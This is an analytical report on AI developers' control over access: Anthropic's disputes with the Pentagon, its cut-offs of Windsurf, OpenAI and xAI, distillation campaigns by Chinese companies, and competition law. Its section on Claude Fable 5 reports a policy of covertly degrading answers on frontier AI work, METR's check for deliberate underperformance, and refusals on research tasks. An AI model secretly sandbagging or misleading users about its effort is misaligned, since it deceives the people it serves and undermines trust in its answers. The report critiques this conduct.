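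OpenAI's current usage policy still requires approval for national security and intelligence work, and a military customer would also need an exception to the weapons ban. OpenAI decides on exceptions case by case, so on paper it has about as much discretion as Anthropic has under its own clause. In practice, the difference is whether a company will refuse when the customer insists. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities, so staff at rival companies may be less willing to give way than their employers.

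### When the customer has power over the supplier

The dispute is good evidence that a state can make a use restriction very expensive for the company that imposes it. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. It refused anyway, so at least one developer will keep a restriction under that kind of pressure. Other developers may have concluded from the dispute that they should accept the Pentagon's terms, and done so quietly, without leaving a court record.

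The dispute is also evidence that restrictions on a state's use of a model depend heavily on that state's cooperation. The Claude Gov models recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores or block anything. If the Pentagon had signed the contract and then used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from press reports. Its strongest protection was its ability to refuse before the contract began. After that, it would have had to rely on courts, Congress and officials willing to follow the rules.

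One case can't show how often governments punish suppliers for such refusals. This one involved unusually public insults from a president and a cabinet secretary, and another administration might have ended the contract without public comment. The case also doesn't show whether Anthropic's refusal protected anyone, since the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and keeps most of what it does with these models secret.

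The case has very little bearing on ordinary customers. A start-up that loses its Claude account can't label Anthropic a security risk, and Anthropic can monitor its requests and cut off its access. Banning the start-up without warning or explanation may be unfair, but the start-up couldn't challenge the ban with Anthropic's constitutional claims, because the First Amendment and the right to due process restrain governments, not private companies.

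## Effects on competitors and customers

Many companies buy access to a developer's models and also compete with that developer. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) explains why this overlap is growing. By early 2026 the leading models had become so similar that developers could charge little extra for them. Developers therefore moved into applications, which their own customers were already selling, to help pay for their data centres. Cursor, for example, built its coding tool largely on Claude, and in February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code to compete with it. A year later, Cursor, Anthropic and Microsoft had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held more than 70% of it.

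An AI developer can compete with the customers who build products on its models, much as Amazon competes with the merchants on its site. Brookings sees no problem with this as long as the platform stays open to everyone. The danger is that the developer will keep the best access for itself or cut off its rivals.

### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding assistant company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's users lost part of their service as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Windsurf complained about the short notice and said it had been willing to pay for all the capacity it needed. Brookings points out that Anthropic was also starting to sell Claude Code to the same programmers and companies. OpenAI never completed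 the purchase, and another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July.

In August, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic considered this a breach of its ban on using Claude to build competing products. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an overview written by ChatGPT-6, reports that OpenAI acknowledged the cut-off and replied that its own API remained open to Anthropic. OpenAI still released GPT-5 that month.

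The next case came in January 2026, when Anthropic blocked xAI's access to Claude. Staff at xAI had been using Cursor, a service that relied on Claude, to help train and test their own model.

OpenAI and xAI had their own models, so they lost a useful tool and a convenient benchmark. Windsurf lost part of what it sold, so its case is better evidence of a developer's power over ordinary customers. The case also shows that customers can learn little about their risk from the wording of a competition clause. Anthropic could have invoked its clause against either Windsurf or Cursor, since both competed with Claude Code, yet it kept supplying Cursor.

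Anthropic made all three of these decisions. Google and OpenAI also have competition clauses, but Brookings cites no case in which either company used one to cut off a customer.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. In one paragraph of the card, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. Its examples of such work were pretraining pipelines (the systems that run the first and largest stage of training), the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and AI chip design.

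Users got a notice when the filters for hacking or biology blocked a request. Fable 5 itself would answer requests about AI development, but less well. Anthropic soon replaced the paragraph describing this limit, but the programmer Willison (2026) had copied it. The paragraph listed three ways to weaken an answer: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the limit would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received.

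*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects objections that researchers posted within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, found it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the policy would hurt people who use AI to fight cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

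Neyshabur's examples seem to go beyond what Anthropic had disclosed, because a model that detects tumours isn't a frontier language model. But the secrecy made such fears hard to dismiss. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) writes as a developer who trains small ranking models for a travel app. If Claude gave bad advice about these models, Ready couldn't tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or the hidden limit had applied. The policy therefore gave people a reason to distrust even answers that Anthropic had not altered.

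Anthropic apologised on 10 June and promised to make the limit visible. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer honest requests, and Anthropic warned that the visible version might produce more false positives. But users who get a notice can rephrase the request or try another company's model, rather than risk unknowingly building on bad advice.

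Under the revised policy, the apps send flagged requests to an Opus model and notify the user. The API blocks the request and returns a reason, and businesses can choose to have a weaker model answer automatically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change on 11 June. The next day the company disabled Fable 5 for everyone because of the government's export-control order, so the hidden version ran for three days at most.

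Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals, but the company kept it and later added another limit. According to Hetzscholdt's overview, when Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it held back improvements in the skills that most directly speed up frontier AI development, such as optimising software for AI chips. The company estimated that the new models were about as good at this work as the earlier Opus 5.5. Most other customers got a clear upgrade. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists lower prices and output up to 30% faster.

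In November, METR also looked for secret underperformance by the model. Hetzscholdt reports that METR found frequent refusals on a handful of AI research tasks, but no meaningful instances of deliberate underperformance. METR acknowledged that its methods might miss sophisticated cases. The result is moderately good evidence that Anthropic kept its promise to stop hiding the limit.

### Safety reasons and commercial benefits

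Anthropic justified the limit by citing the risk of speeding up AI development. It was particularly worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. If a careless developer takes longer to build a dangerous model, governments and other companies have more time to prepare.

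Nearly everyone who builds frontier language models competes with Anthropic. Even if Anthropic cared only about safety, a limit that delays a careless company by six months would also give Anthropic six months without that company's product on the market. Its system card reflects both the safety purpose and the competitive one. The passage introducing the limit gives the safety reason, and a later heading calls the original version "competitive use safeguards".

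Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic may have had a little of each motive and that both are legitimate, because it has no duty to help others build frontier models. That is a fair defence of refusing openly, but it doesn't justify selling someone an answer and secretly making it worse, which Mowshowitz considered a serious mistake. Anthropic's risk assessment for Fable 5 includes the risk that a misaligned model undermines research at other AI companies. The hidden limit could have done similar damage to a rival's work, although Anthropic chose it and disclosed it in advance.

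The most serious objection, made by Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, is that Anthropic still uses its best model for its own frontier research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. If outsiders can't get comparable help, Anthropic's lead will tend to grow. Anthropic can reply that it trusts its own safeguards more than other companies', but it is not a neutral judge. Its decision in November to delay training its next model is better evidence of concern about the pace of development, because the delay slowed Anthropic too.

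The limit also affects some rivals much more than others. OpenAI and Google can use their own models for the same work, so the limit probably slows them very little, even though they are among the closest to building systems as powerful as Anthropic's. A university or new company without a frontier model has to rely on somebody else's. The limit is therefore better at keeping new developers away from the frontier than at slowing those already there. That may still reduce risk, since each additional developer might be careless, but an established company would also want it for commercial reasons.

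### Distillation by Chinese companies

A limit on using a model for AI development restricts what customers can ask, but distillers can learn a great deal from answers to ordinary questions. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation campaigns, according to Lawfare. Google described one that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A busy programmer could send that many messages in a few weeks, so an AI company would have trouble spotting such a campaign by examining one account at a time.

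The US government took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the copies did not match American models' full abilities but sold for less, and that distillation let companies remove safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued the copies' abilities might not last as US companies got better at blocking distillation.

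On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

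| Company | Period alleged | US models allegedly used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT |

The companies allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, services that hide users' identities, and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", using software that automatically switched routes when a developer blocked one. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with filters against distillation, and the model had been on sale for less than three months by the date of the advisory. If the allegation is right, neither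 the filters nor the regional ban stopped Moonshot.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, before GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use. These problems are a reason not to rely on every entry, but they don't disprove the campaigns, which the developers had reported separately.

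The agencies accept that distillation is a "legitimate and useful technique". Their stronger complaint is about how the companies got access, allegedly by evading regional bans and breaking the developers' terms.

### How much does distillation explain?

The three US agencies say that distillation lets the Chinese companies develop a frontier model much faster and more cheaply. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

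The amount of data the companies collected shows how much they wanted it, but is weak evidence that it improved their models. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens of output from American models would be less than 0.1% of the total. That percentage could understate the effect, since a small set of well-worked solutions can improve a model's reasoning far more than the same amount of ordinary web text.

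The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. But DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. People who took it as the full cost of building a frontier model were therefore mistaken, whether or not DeepSeek used distilled data.

Kratsios's prediction provides a way to test how much distillation matters. If US developers block most distillation and Chinese models then fall further behind, distillation was probably important. If the gap instead stays near the four to eight months that the AI Security Institute reported between the best closed and open models in December 2025, the Chinese companies' own research probably matters more. Chip export controls would complicate the test because they also affect the gap.

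Beliefs about how China's AI industry rose are shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not", according to an analyst quoted by ASIS International. Under its April plan, the White House will share information about distillation with American companies and help them coordinate. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers much.

The agencies' advice could also hurt honest customers. They recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, which a start-up might do when it processes a backlog of documents. They also recommend that developers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, which is close to what Anthropic had apologised for in June. The agencies have a practical reason for secrecy, since a distiller that notices it has been blocked can try another route. But the alleged distillers also test the quality of the answers they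 collect, so they may notice the change when a wrongly suspected start-up doesn't.

### When competition law could apply

Competition law rarely forces a company to sell to a rival. A claim against a developer would usually depend on whether the developer has enough market power, whether its conduct keeps rivals from what they need to compete (foreclosure), whether it has a good justification, and whether it could achieve the same aim with a less restrictive measure.

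Brookings cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so a court would want better figures. US courts seldom find monopoly power at a share below 50%. The European Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40%, which would put Anthropic near that threshold. A court might also look at a narrower market, such as models for coding, where the shares could be quite different.

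Foreclosure would be hard to prove while customers have alternatives. Brookings observes that a coding company cut off by Anthropic could turn to similarly capable models from OpenAI or Google. If all three refused, it could use a cheaper open model from China, such as GLM-5, whose developer, Zhipu (now Z.AI), is one of the six companies in the advisory. Distillation may therefore help keep the market competitive for application companies, even if it is unfair to the developers whose models were copied.

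American law is especially lenient towards a company that, acting alone, refuses to deal with another. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its competitors. *Aspen Skiing* (1985) provides a narrow exception. In that case, a company with monopoly power ended a profitable arrangement with a rival and wouldn't sell to it even at the normal retail price. Windsurf's position was partly similar, because Anthropic turned away a paying customer it had previously supplied. But the exception would help Windsurf only if Anthropic had monopoly power.

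European law could be more favourable to the customer. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's highest court required a rival to show that it couldn't do without the dominant company's facility. The court relaxed this test in 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. If a dominant company built a platform for other companies to use, denying one of them access can be unlawful even if the platform isn't indispensable. Anthropic and OpenAI built their APIs for outside developers, so the ruling could apply to them if they were dominant. But the court accepted that protecting a platform's security can justify a refusal.

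Hetzscholdt describes a recent case in which Meta changed the terms for reaching WhatsApp's users. The European Commission ordered Meta to restore access for rival AI assistants on the earlier terms while the Commission continued its investigation. The order was provisional and concerned access to a messaging service, not to a model.

A competition clause is part of an agreement, so it also falls under the competition rules on agreements, which don't always require a monopoly. US courts ask whether the restriction substantially harms competition, whether it has benefits, and whether the company could get those benefits in a less restrictive way. The EU test is similar but also requires that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. A clause against using a model's outputs to build a direct rival would be easier to defend than one that could cover any product overlapping with the company's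 own.

Safety arguments have a mixed record in these cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected an association's claim that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In *Hilti* (1991), a European court ruled that a dominant maker of nail guns was not entitled to exclude rivals' nails because it thought them unsafe, since public authorities could deal with unsafe products. A developer arguing that rival models are dangerous would have to distinguish these cases, and could do so by saying that its own model would be contributing to the danger and that no authority yet regulates the risk adequately.

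Anthropic would also have to explain why a milder measure wouldn't work. Its switch from hidden to visible limits shows that at least one was available. It could also create a verification programme for AI researchers, like those it runs for security and biology, and admit rivals that meet a published safety standard.

US law is stricter when competitors act together. Companies can probably follow the agencies' advice to share signs of distillation safely if they exchange technical details, such as the addresses of fraudulent accounts. An agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to refuse service to a particular start-up would carry much more legal risk.

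Brookings supports a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator to ban unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. Anthropic could still sell Claude Code under this rule, but it would need a good reason to supply Cursor but refuse Windsurf. According to Brookings, the proposal would need a new law, which Congress is unlikely to pass soon.

### Lock-in, research and investment

A few effects on competitors are well documented. Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI lost access, and METR encountered refusals on AI research tasks. Most of the larger claims on either side are still predictions.

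One effect on customers is lock-in. A company that changes its supplier may have to rebuild its software, repeat its accuracy tests and explain the new model's behaviour to its own customers. According to Hetzscholdt's overview, the US Federal Trade Commission found that partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers could increase the cost of switching, but this doesn't show how many customers are locked in. Competition clauses probably contribute more to another kind of lock-in. They may stop a customer from using its saved Claude outputs to train a cheaper model of its own, even though they don't stop it from moving to GPT.

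The evidence of the limit's effect on research consists mainly of complaints. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Futurism, said that Fable 5 refused interesting machine-learning work or secretly did it badly. Such complaints show that the limit worried people, but not how many projects it delayed. Anthropic says the limit shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research. It could support this claim by publishing how many flagged requests came from universities and how many of those were flagged by mistake.

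The cost of computing is probably a much higher barrier to new frontier developers than any contract. Brookings cites an estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon would spend $610 billion on capital projects in 2026, and even Apple chose to use Google's models instead of building its own at that scale. Restrictions on access matter more to companies that hope to enter the market cheaply, because a strong model's outputs could replace some of the data and computing they can't afford.

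Developers argue that this is why they need protection. If rivals can copy an expensive model for a fraction of its cost, companies have less reason to build the next one. The argument is plausible, but so far spending hasn't fallen. The $610 billion is about three times what the same four companies spent two years earlier, and the alleged distillation campaigns were under way for most of that time. The companies might have invested even more without distillation, or competition from cheaper Chinese models might have pushed them to spend more to stay ahead.
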